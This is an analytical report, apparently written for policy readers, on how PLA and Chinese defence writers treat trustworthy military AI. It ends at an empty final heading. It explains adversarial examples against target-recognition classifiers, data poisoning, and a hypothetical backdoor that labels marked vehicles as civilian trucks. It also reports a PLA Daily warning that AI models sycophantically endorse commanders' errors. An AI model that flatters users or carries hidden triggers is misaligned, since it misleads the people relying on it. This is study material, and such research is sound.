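# PLA Research on Trustworthy Military AI: Testing, Robustness and Adversarial Vulnerability

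## Military target recognition, its weaknesses and the Chinese sources on it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software identifies objects in sensor images, such as tanks, trucks and frigates. Engineers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have written openly for years about how such software works and how an enemy could fool it. Their work is part of a larger Chinese literature on trustworthy military AI, meaning AI whose behaviour a commander can rely on. That literature ranges from newspaper essays to laboratory experiments with radar images. It may show whether the writers care about safety or mainly about weapons that work in battle, and how far the PLA trusts the AI it already fields.

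### Intelligentization and the people who write about it

Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and support. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as the third step in a series. Mechanization gave the PLA modern weapons in large numbers, and informatization then collected digital data from those weapons and connected them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the resulting large volume of data and to automate weapons, so that decisions come faster. Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, called for faster intelligentization in a 2017 speech, according to Bresnick (2024) in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Bresnick adds that the definitions remain deliberately vague and that the PLA had released no official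 guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. In July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system" and carry out rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation, as Varma (2026) reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.

Four kinds of institution publish on the subject. The first is the PLA's own universities, above all the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, its main technical school. The second is the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which works on doctrine as well as technology. The third is the research institutes of state-owned defence companies. The fourth is civilian universities with defence ties, including Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. Sizov (Сизов, 2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, counts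 both among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", an elite group of schools that help the PLA. Of the 59 journal articles that Bresnick examined most closely, 20 had authors from the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from universities outside the PLA.

### How a network labels an image

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each label on the network's list, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the early layers slide small filters across the picture to detect edges and bright spots, and later layers combine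 these into larger shapes.

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Engineers run thousands of correctly labelled images through the network in batches. After each batch, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the right answers. The training program works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this until the answers stop improving.

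Training picks up whatever separates the labels in the training pictures, including accidental features. If every tank in the set stands on grass, grass may raise the score for "tank". An ordinary classifier also has no label for "none of these", so it gives a type of vehicle that was missing from the training set the label of one that was in it, sometimes with a high score. Sun (孙), Chen (陈) and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the method itself in *深度卷积神经网络图像识别模型对抗鲁棒性技术综述*, a review of adversarial robustness written mostly at NUDT. They write that recognition models can give only limited guarantees of reliable performance because the models rest on statistical learning and depend on large, high-quality training sets.

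### Adversarial examples and other attacks

Unfamiliar images cause errors by chance. An adversarial example causes one by design: somebody alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, an NUDT paper, use the standard definition. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y, while D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

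Here x is the original image, a grid of pixel values, and y is its true label. F is the classifier, which assigns a label to an image. The attacker adds δ, a second grid of values, to the original pixel by pixel. D measures the distance between the original and altered images, and ε is the limit on that distance, set low enough that the change escapes notice. The attacker thus makes the classifier give a wrong label while hardly changing the image.

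The meaning of "hardly" depends on the choice of D. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, another is the number of pixels changed, and a third is the straight-line distance between the two grids. An attack can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, changing one pixel from black to white scores only 1 on the second measure but the maximum on the first.

An attacker finds δ by changing the pixels step by step to raise the loss, keeping δ within ε and the model's weights fixed. Training instead adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest such attacks, takes a single step and shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss more.

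Researchers still disagree about why such a small change is enough. Peng and colleagues list several hypotheses, including that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the space of possible images, and that the boundary between two labels is tilted unfavourably. The easiest hypothesis to follow is that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. As an invented example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so it typically shifts the score by only about 0.05. If this explanation is right, a model can handle ordinary noise well and still fail under a calculated change no bigger than the noise.

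Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he has the model itself, including its weights, and can compute the harmful direction exactly. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's outputs. He can estimate the direction by sending the model many queries, or he can build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the result carries over. Of the 32 attack methods in Sun and colleagues' table, 16 are white-box, 15 are black-box, and one works both ways. An attacker can't query an enemy's missile seeker, so in war he is more likely to use a substitute. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial examples transfer well between different radar recognition models. The strength of the method also matters. Sun and colleagues reproduce results from a test on radar images of ships, in which the models' average accuracy was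 29% under one strong white-box attack and 63% under a black-box one. It was also 63% under the simple one-step method, so an engineer who tests only against weak attacks will overestimate a model's robustness.

In a digital attack, the attacker feeds an altered file straight into the model. In a physical attack, he changes the object or its surroundings, and the change must still work after the victim's sensor has taken the picture. Physical attacks are possible but much harder, since sensor noise, filtering and a new viewing angle can all destroy a delicate pattern. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, notes that a few pieces of tape can make an autonomous car speed through a stop sign, and that small changes to an image can make a classifier call a turtle a rifle. The tape has to be in exactly the right place, which seldom happens by chance in everyday life. Danks argues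 that in war the enemy has the time and the motive to work out the placement, and that militaries most want to send machines into areas the enemy controls.

The attacks described so far alter the inputs a model receives in use, not the model itself. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training set and the model learns errors from them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has chosen. A model with a backdoor might label vehicles correctly in every acceptance test but label any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a civilian truck. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished model or its software. Backdoors are especially hard to find by testing because testers would have to guess the trigger.

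### What radar images look like

Much of the NUDT work concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which is carried on an aircraft or satellite. The radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, whose delay gives the distance to whatever reflected them. Separating two objects at the same distance requires a narrow beam, which would normally require a very long antenna. SAR instead collects echoes from many points along its flight path, and a computer combines them as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of path had received them all. Because the radar supplies its own illumination and microwaves pass through cloud, SAR works at night and in bad weather.

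The result resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, which is misleading. Brightness in it has nothing to do with colour or sunlight: it shows how much energy came back to the radar. A smooth road reflects the pulse away and comes out black. A right-angled metal corner sends most of it straight back and comes out as a glaring spot. Peng and colleagues accordingly model the whole echo of a target as a sum over separate reflecting parts,

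E(f, φ) = E₁(f, φ) + E₂(f, φ) + … + E_N(f, φ),

where f is the radar frequency, φ the viewing angle and N the number of parts. Each term depends on the strength, position and shape of one part.

A tank in such an image is therefore a cluster of bright points next to a dark radar shadow, with no clear outline of turret and tracks. If the tank turns a few degrees, other corners face the radar, and the points brighten or vanish. The tops of tall objects appear to lean towards the radar because their echoes arrive first. Interference between echoes covers the image with speckle, and strong points spread into neighbouring pixels. Reading these images takes training, and there are far too many for trained analysts to read, so ATR software is useful. It searches a scene for suspicious clusters, discards the obvious clutter and passes the rest to a classifier. Researchers mostly test the classifier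 on MSTAR, an American set of vehicle images from the 1990s.

Radar also makes human oversight less effective as a safeguard. Danks recommends having people make or supervise the decision, because a person can immediately recognize a turtle that a classifier mistakes for a rifle. He concedes that this fails in reconnaissance, where there is too much data to check by hand. In SAR images, people without training also cannot tell a genuine bright spot from a planted one.

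### How far to trust the open sources

Secrecy limits what open Chinese sources can reveal. Ten departments issued a set of 30 articles (Jiang, 2025, *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled*) that has governed military information on the Chinese internet since 1 March 2025. One article bans publishing military secrets, defence industry secrets or unpublished information, according to Hope (2025), in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*. Hope links the rules to official fear of foreign analysts. In December 2024 the Ministry of State Security had warned that open information was becoming a source of leaks. Even so, a PLA watcher in Taipei told CNN (2025) that the PLA's official outlets remain among the most prolific military media in the world.

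Bresnick warns that writers outside the PLA have limited access to sensitive technology, and that those inside may not know about the latest systems or may be barred from discussing them. Wang and colleagues, who read more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, caution that academic findings might not match what PLA units do. These limits matter least for a radar experiment on a public image set, because other laboratories can repeat it even if the paper omits details. But such an experiment tests a laboratory model, and the software in a Chinese missile may perform better or worse.

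State censorship and self-censorship affect the tone of Chinese sources as well as their content. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that nothing appears in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, without institutional authorization. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. He reads the rise as evidence of what the institution has publicly committed to, but it cannot show what officers privately believe.

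Chinese official media do publish criticism of the PLA, but indirectly. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, finds a large body of evidence in these media, most of it untranslated, that China's leaders recognise serious shortcomings in the PLA. In the testimony to a US congressional commission on which the article is based, Blasko described admissions of problems buried in otherwise glowing reports. Critics often avoid naming who is at fault. For example, Zhang (张, 2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a *PLA Daily* commentary on the race to intelligentize, complains that "some units" have received new equipment but still plan operations by old habits.

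Some authors also phrase criticism as advice. Urging the PLA to build better test ranges, for example, implies that the present ones fall short. Bresnick counts such recommendations as evidence of perceived weakness, because open criticism can harm an author's career. This reading is sensible but can go too far, since some advice is boilerplate, some repeats problems that every army has, and an engineer presenting a new defence has good reason to call the threat grave. Nor does silence on a topic reliably show a lack of concern. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or uncontrolled AI in articles from January 2024 to July 2025, but Bresnick had found worries about escalation in articles from 2020 to 2022, and *PLA Daily* printed a warning about both dangers in November 2026.

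It helps to ask of each source what harm it describes, what remedy it proposes (such as more training data, a stricter test, a human check or a limit on use), and whether the doubts it raises keep any system out of use. The kind of harm can be unclear because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from attack. The word can hide the difference between a fear of killing civilians or starting a war by accident and a fear that a missile will miss.

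In a November article on how combat systems become intelligent, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, published on the PLA's news site China Military Online (中国军网), Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng warn that people may not notice an opaque system's misjudgement in time or be able to say who is responsible for it. They add that poisoned data can corrupt models, adversarial attacks can mislead sensors, and highly autonomous weapons may make conflict more likely. Their remedies are mostly engineering measures: traceable decisions, human review points, and an automatic handover to people when the machine's confidence is low. To address the danger of conflict, they want final human control and international rules. They also propose making the results of stability tests a precondition for putting any intelligent system into use, but they name no system that has failed such a test or had to wait for one.

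## What Chinese defence writers mean by trustworthy AI

The Chinese term for trustworthy AI, 可信人工智能, comes from civilian science. Chinese accounts credit the computer scientist He Jifeng with introducing it at a Xiangshan science meeting in 2017, though the idea probably did not originate with him. In July of that year the State Council issued a national AI plan. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* paraphrases the plan as calling for careful management to make AI "trustable and reliable". *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, points out that the plan also called for AI in military command and defence equipment.

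In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session to ensure the "security, reliability, and controllability" of AI. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the first high-profile Chinese paper on the subject, quotes him near the start. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published it with JD Explore Academy, part of the online retailer JD. In its five-part framework, a trustworthy system is reliable and controllable, is transparent and explainable, protects data, makes clear who is responsible for what, and respects diversity and inclusiveness. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), found that the list matches one from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and comes close to the OECD's definition.

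Most of the white paper's remedies suit companies and their customers better than an army. CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without sharing their data, and differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record. They also want more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. Testing is central to their plans, and in April 2021 CAICT had already invited Chinese companies to submit products for its first official trustworthiness evaluation. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) again centred its account of AI governance on trustworthiness and safety.

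Defence writers were discussing the weak explainability of machine learning before the white paper appeared. Bresnick's notes include a July 2020 article in *Tactical Missile Technology*, in which Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou mention the problem while discussing how to evaluate a missile seeker's resistance to jamming. A month later, Zeng Zilin raised it in *National Defense Technology*, in an article about how the US Army was adopting AI. Defence writers therefore probably took the vocabulary from the same international discussion that CAICT drew on, and partly from the American military.

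The defence list is narrower than the civilian one. Bresnick sorts the doubts he found under explainability, controllability, reliability, robustness or security, predictability and bias. He has no separate headings for data protection or inclusiveness, but he includes predictability, which CAICT does not list separately. Because the headings are Bresnick's and "trustworthy" was not one of his search terms, they are better evidence of which doubts the writers raise than of how the writers would define 可信人工智能. Together, the doubts suggest a working definition of a trustworthy system as one whose operators can see why it acts as it does, can stop it, and have good reason to expect that it will work in battle as it did on the test range.

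### One word for safety and security

The white paper's translators rendered *anquan*, the first word of Xi's 2018 phrase, as "security", but "safety" would be just as correct. An engineer following the phrase could therefore start by trying to prevent either accidents or hacking.

Translators have rendered 人工智能安全 differently even in titles. It is "AI security" in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) and "AI safety" in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), a Chinese framework that a European standards project circulated in English. In DigiChina's translation, the white paper says people have worried about AI's "security issues" since Isaac Asimov proposed his laws of robotics in 1942. That worry was about safety, since Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. In one sentence, the framework promises to ensure AI safety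 and to act on risks to national security, and the Chinese word for both is *anquan*.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An officer who writes that a target recognition system still has *anquan* problems may mean that it could mistake a bus for a missile launcher, or that an enemy could make it do so. Bresnick explains in an endnote that he chose between the two translations from context, but some cases are hard to settle even then. For example, he cites a concern, from an article on automated network defence, that configuration errors in complex AI systems will lead to "security risks". Either translation could fit, because a configuration error is an accident but in a network-defence system it may let an attacker in. A smaller ambiguity affects the word 可解释性, which can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability".

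For this reason, a count of how often Chinese authors mention "safety" says little if it comes from translations.

### Bresnick's sample and his table of concerns

Bresnick used a snapshot of CNKI, China's largest academic database, taken on 30 March 2023. He searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2022 for "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" combined with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and for "weapon" combined with "artificial intelligence". He discarded irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 articles in full. Of these, 59 discussed barriers to developing or fielding military AI, and he recorded the concerns and recommendations in each.

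Authors from the PLA, the defence industry and civilian universities wrote 48 of the 59 articles. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence links and one came from researchers at a ministry. NUDT leads Bresnick's count of affiliations with 14, followed by an institute with six. Over three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. The articles include technical papers, legal and ethical discussions, yearly surveys of a field and reports on what foreign militaries are doing.

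Three of the four military search terms belong to nuclear strategy, so the sample leans towards authors who think about crises between great powers. An engineering paper on fooling radar classifiers would probably not have qualified, because its abstract may mention neither weapons nor deterrence. In the rows for "nuclear weapons", the appendix repeats the Chinese for "deterrence". This is probably a typing error, and it matters little because Bresnick searched separately for the Chinese word for "weapon", which is part of the term for "nuclear weapon".

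His table of concerns has 20 entries under six headings. The plain definitions in the middle column below are additions to it.

| Property | In plain terms | Doubts recorded by Bresnick |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can see why the system gave its answer | One of the main bottlenecks in AI's development; machine learning is a "black box"; a danger in nuclear command or early warning |
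| Controllability | People can restrain or stop the system | Military use needs restrictions; people may be unable to control AI completely, which could endanger society |
| Reliability | The system does its job time after time | Poor reliability makes military use harder; in weapons it could raise the chance of war between great powers |
| Robustness or security | The system keeps working under new conditions or attack | Adversarial examples can deceive networks trained on particular datasets |
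| Predictability | People can foresee what the system will do | Neural networks and fuzzy logic reduce it; accidents and mistakes become more likely |
| Bias | Errors lean systematically in one direction | A significant concern, above all in image recognition |

Eight of the 20 entries concern explainability and only two concern robustness or security. These counts are a poor guide to how much Chinese researchers worry about each, because the entries are examples and not a tally of articles. The counts also reflect who is in the sample, since strategists and lawyers can discuss black-box AI in general terms, while robustness is mostly studied by engineers, who publish on it at length elsewhere.

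Several of the doubts come from a few papers, often about another country's army. Bresnick cites Zeng's article on the US Army for the concerns that present AI is narrow, weakly explainable and vulnerable to adversarial examples. His only example of an expert who explicitly urges caution in applying military AI is Ma Zhixuan, who writes about the American kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Writers may discuss American problems as a safer way to criticize the PLA, or they may mean only the American case. Bresnick tries to mark which concerns are specific to China, and most of the concerns in the table apply to AI in general.

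His chapter on data contains more complaints about the PLA itself, including that some military records exist only on paper. Some authors make similar complaints about testing standards.

### Four reasons for distrust

Many of these writers fear that untrustworthy AI could start a war or make one worse. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, writing in *Foreign Affairs Review*, warn that losing control of an AI system could lead to escalation and that relying on one too heavily could cause accidental escalation. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing worry about biased intelligence software that produces misjudgements and false alarms. If early-warning software reports an attack and nobody can see why, commanders who have minutes to decide may fire first. Cyberattacks add to the problem, because a government that can't tell whether an enemy has penetrated its networks can't be sure that its warnings are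 genuine.

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting link the risk of civilian deaths to a limit on what machines can understand. They argue that AI cannot reason beyond mathematical calculation, so it cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Other writers in the sample treat the difficulty of distinguishing military from civilian targets as a sensor problem, for instance when identifying ships in crowded waters. Better sensors and more training data might solve that problem, but they would not resolve Cai and Dai's objection that AI cannot make value judgements.

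Friendly fire gets much less space. Bresnick names it among his main findings, next to civilian deaths, but does not develop it.

The fourth reason is that people will not use a system they distrust. In an article on military communication networks, Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang expect that operators may not trust a machine's recommendation if they can't see the grounds for it. Bresnick concludes that soldiers would use such systems badly or not at all. The PLA would then lose much of the speed expected from intelligentization, since a commander who checks every recommendation by hand decides no faster than before. Zhang and Du point to the opposite mistake, automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. To avoid both mistakes, an army needs operators who trust a system about as much as it deserves.

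Escalation and civilian deaths are safety concerns in the ordinary sense, operators' distrust is a concern about winning, and friendly fire is both. In practice these concerns overlap. A missile that hits a ferry instead of a frigate kills civilians and misses its target, so an engineer can work on the classifier without deciding which failure matters more.

The safety concerns in the sample come more from people who study war than from weapons engineers. The articles that Bresnick cites for escalation come largely from journals of international relations and security studies, and some of his references for control and human oversight come from university journals in Karamay and Hangzhou. The missile engineers Ning and Hu, by contrast, appear under explainability, in a paper about performance under jamming. The division isn't clean, since *National Defense Technology* carried articles of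 both kinds.

The remedies that Chinese defence writers propose are a reason not to read too much into their safety concerns. A writer who truly feared accidental war might be expected to ask for limits on use, but Bresnick records only one call for restrictions on deploying military AI, besides Ma's plea for caution. He also reports long lists of technologies for data, networks and sensors that the writers want China to develop.

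### What such writing proves

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence doubted that America's rivals would hold their military AI to such standards. Bresnick cites its final report as an example of the American view that his evidence contradicts. He found that most of the Chinese experts who discuss AI's shortcomings question whether the technology can yet be used responsibly and effectively. He says these doubts largely match those of the US Defense Department.

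The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the commission's doubt was about how rival states would behave, while Bresnick's evidence is about what Chinese experts write. An army may field a weapon that its country's engineers distrust. Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence these experts have in the PLA or the wider defence establishment. His study is good evidence that some people in China have these misgivings, but it can't show whether the misgivings delay anything.

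The Lancaster study is less reassuring. It covers 140 CNKI articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contain both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事). Most were written by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The articles total more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and the researchers read each one and also used software to count words. They found a near-consensus that AI will transform war, and an overwhelming demand that China act quickly. Some of the Chinese scholars call advancing the military use of AI a "necessary" option for armies everywhere, despite concerns about safety and reliability.

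*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites only one article for that last finding, a 2020 overview by Liu and Wang in the magazine *Military Digest*. It has better evidence for the general mood, since only a few of the 140 articles urge caution. Its example is a 2022 *Military Digest* article in which Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI would be useless or even harmful to the PLA's modernization. They thought AI might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". In the passages the study quotes, they object to wasted effort and a weaker army, and do not mention accidents or civilians.

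Fear of falling behind helps explain why so few writers want to slow down. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University wrote in 2016 that China could catch up in mechanization by buying newer equipment, and in informatization given enough time. But he thought a latecomer to intelligentization might face a war before it had caught up. The United States appears in 90 of the 140 articles, and authors name it more often than all other countries combined. The Lancaster study warns that such a race can push any state to shorten its tests and deploy weapons before it fully understands them.

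Bresnick and the Lancaster study used the same database and overlapping years, so much of the contrast between them must come from their search terms. Searching for terms about nuclear stability finds writers who study how crises go wrong. The Lancaster study acknowledges that its own search, for titles containing "intelligent" and "military", favours writers who promote intelligentization. The choice of sources may also explain why the articles that Wang and colleagues read barely mention escalation or uncontrolled AI, since most came from PLA newspapers and engineering journals such as *Acta Armamentarii* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. Both results could therefore be right even if Chinese strategists did not lose interest in escalation after 2022.

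Wang and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the silence. PLA researchers may not care about these risks or may not appreciate them, they may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or they may leave them to civilian experts. An exception in their material is Shi Haiming of NUDT, who wrote with two co-authors in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States, to intervene abroad. Such worries about the danger another country's AI poses to peace may be sincere, but they put no limits on the PLA.

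The same people are often both doubtful and enthusiastic. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think that emerging technologies could upset strategic stability, and several call AI a "double-edged sword". But they still appear to favour developing the weapons, because they see them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. The most plausible reading of all three studies is that Chinese defence writers really do consider current AI untrustworthy, but very few of them regard this as a reason to stop developing it.

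Because Chinese defence writers use imported vocabulary, it is hard to tell how sincere their concern is. An author who lists explainability, reliability and robustness may have encountered problems with them in a laboratory or may be repeating a standard list. A description of a specific failure, its cause and its effect in combat is better evidence of concern than a sentence that names all six properties.

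### Newer words for distrust

Articles from 2024 onwards pay more attention to how users interact with AI systems. Wang and colleagues group the concerns under scarce data and weak algorithms, poor AI literacy among decision-makers, and new vulnerabilities, whereas Bresnick grouped those he found by properties of the technology. Part of this difference arises because the foreign analysts chose the headings, but some of the Chinese authors' terms are also new. They write about hallucinations, in which a language model presents something false as fact, and "information cocoons", in which users overlook any source or explanation that the system doesn't show them. Some worry about errors so unlike human ones that users fail to notice them.

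Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College places much of the responsibility for trustworthy AI on its users. He argues that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users have to ask the right questions, know its limits and settle who is accountable. On this view, trustworthiness depends partly on the officer using the model, and the PLA can improve it through training without needing a better algorithm.

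In 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. According to Liu's summary in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article attributes the problem to training methods and human feedback, and describes models that endorse a user's blatant error over the facts. In a headquarters, a sycophantic model could confirm the plan a commander had already chosen and hide the alternatives. *PLA Daily* called sycophancy a "severe threat" and expected it to increase miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. Unlike errors caused by adversarial examples, sycophancy can occur without enemy interference, and a model could pass every robustness test and still be sycophantic.

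The older terms remain in use. A 2025 article in *Acta Automatica Sinica* uses 可解释, the word Bresnick translates as "explainable", in its title to describe a method for predicting the course of a wargame. Sheng, Liang and Song still wrote of opaque models and adversarial attacks in November 2026. The vocabulary has grown as language models have spread, and the newer terms more often describe particular failures than define trustworthy AI as a whole.

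Chinese defence writers rarely treat political reliability as part of trustworthy AI. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article or report specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although civilian authorities issued several rules on AI-generated content in the same period, some with penalties for output that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted in any system it adopts, but leave open whether that assumption is sound.

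Official publications discuss distrust of AI but still call for its rapid adoption. In 2026, *PLA Daily* also published a commentary on the American and Israeli use of AI against Iran. According to Liu's summary in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary said that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate the technology faster.

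## Who publishes on AI robustness in China's military research system

Bresnick and the Lancaster researchers read articles one by one, so together they covered fewer than 300. Software can count tens of thousands of papers and show which military institutions publish on a subject, in which language, and whether their output is growing, but not whether the PLA asked for the work or uses it. Paper counts are especially weak evidence in fields that militaries dominate, because less of the work is published, according to *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A high count of robustness papers would prove that PLA researchers know about the problem, but a low count would prove very little because they may keep their results secret.

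### The baseline from the 2010s

In *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, a CSET data brief, Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) counted papers from 2010 to 2019 by authors in the PLA, the People's Armed Police and the Ministry of Public Security. They searched CNKI and several worldwide databases and matched papers to institutions by authors' stated affiliations. A paper counted for the PLA if it had at least one PLA author, even if the others were all civilians. They did not check whether authors held second posts elsewhere. The count included military hospitals, and 12% of the AI papers had an author at a hospital or other medical organization.

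The security forces published 83% of all their papers in Chinese venues. For AI papers the share was 93%, with 51,602 appearing only in CNKI and 3,734 elsewhere. Someone who read only the worldwide databases would have seen about one AI paper in 15, but English papers were still a fair guide to the subjects these researchers worked on. Murdick and colleagues grouped papers that cite one another into clusters, and of the 1,690 AI clusters with security-force papers in CNKI, all but one also had some in English.

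From 2017 to 2019, the security forces' total output fell by roughly 3% a year, while their AI papers increased by 18% a year, or about 1,100 papers. The worldwide total also fell by just under 2% a year, so part of the security forces' decline may have causes outside the PLA rather than reflect growing secrecy.

Computer vision was the largest named field, with 5,503 papers, followed by robotics (546) and language processing (383). A mixed category of general AI was larger, with 6,661 papers, and included military subjects such as targeting and multi-target tracking. These figures cover only papers in clusters where at least a quarter of the work concerned AI, which is about 27% of the 49,105 AI papers that the authors sorted. The number of computer vision papers suggests that the PLA had good reason to care about adversarial examples, since it was investing heavily in software that such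 examples can fool.

Murdick and colleagues give no figure for robustness in their brief. The closest related item is a $1.1 million contest that the PLA Rocket Force launched in 2020, in which university teams built image recognition for missile guidance that had to work in cluttered surroundings. They also give no separate figure for NUDT or the Academy of Military Sciences, which they group in one row with the ground forces and several other PLA bodies. That row contains more than half of the vision papers.

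### PLA universities and the Seven Sons

In a supplement that extends the data to 2020, CSET looked at universities separately. It searched for publications from 37 PLA-run schools, including NUDT, and found that they too published more AI research in Chinese than in English. Their English output had grown since 2017, and by 2020 AI made up 19% of everything they published.

The Seven Sons, which answer to the industry ministry, published more AI papers than any other group in the supplement. In 2018 their AI papers outside CNKI (3,802) outnumbered those in it (3,781), which had not happened at the PLA's own schools. An English-language count therefore captures much more of the Seven Sons' work than of the PLA's, and will make the civilian schools look more dominant than they are.

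Two PLA bodies that CSET considered key drivers of military AI, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, published very little. CSET found none of their AI papers outside CNKI. CSET suggests that their staff may publish under other affiliations or that their research may be classified. If so, publication counts understate their AI research, even though the PLA's interest in AI may be strongest at these two bodies.

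### Newer counts of safety and adversarial AI

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language papers on AI safety, which it defines broadly to include robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 papers with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one, or 21% and 12% of the world total. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%. China's share is higher, at 16%, among the most cited tenth of papers.

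Two Chinese organizations, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are among the ten that publish the most AI safety papers in ETO's data. The top ten includes no PLA school and none of the Seven Sons. Microsoft is tenth with 326 papers, so NUDT has at most that many. This limit covers all AI safety research, not just robustness, but it is the closest public figure to a count of NUDT's papers.

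Safety research is a small part of AI research everywhere, about 2% between 2018 and 2023 according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Chinese authors were less prominent in it than in AI as a whole. An earlier ETO analysis, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, found that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021.

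A trained classifier picks out these papers. ETO's *Documentation* of the underlying database gives its precision as 73.1%, so about 73 of every 100 papers labelled "AI safety" belong there, and its recall as 79.8%, so it finds about 80 of every 100 papers that it should. If those rates hold for Chinese papers, the two errors largely cancel out, and the corrected total is 6,772 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 6,200. The errors might not cancel out for a single university with a few dozen papers. People also find the category hard to apply. When a second group of readers labelled 256 articles, they agreed with the first group on only 75% of them.

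The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) has a category closer to robustness, adversarial AI, in which it counts only the most cited 10% of papers. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) ranked China first, with 30.9% of such papers from 2018 to 2022, against 25.1% for the United States. In an update for 2019 to 2023, ASPI put China at 31.1% and the runner-up at 19.5%, and found seven of the ten leading institutions in China. The University of California was the leading institution in the 2023 figures. NUDT led the world in two other categories, electronic warfare and advanced aircraft engines.

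ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent manipulation of the results, so outsiders can't check what "adversarial AI" includes. ASPI's 2026 update found China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies, but the public summary, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, has no figure for adversarial AI. Since 2025 ASPI has also ranked more than 40 universities by technology, but those rankings are behind a paywall.

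An older study treated robustness as a separate field and compared publications by country, not by institution. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it found that the United States published the most on robustness and that Chinese interest was growing.

There is no public count of robustness papers by authors with military ties. The ETO and ASPI figures show that China as a whole publishes heavily in this area, but not how much of the work comes from the PLA. English-language data suggest that most of China's papers come from civilian institutions.

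### How to count military robustness papers

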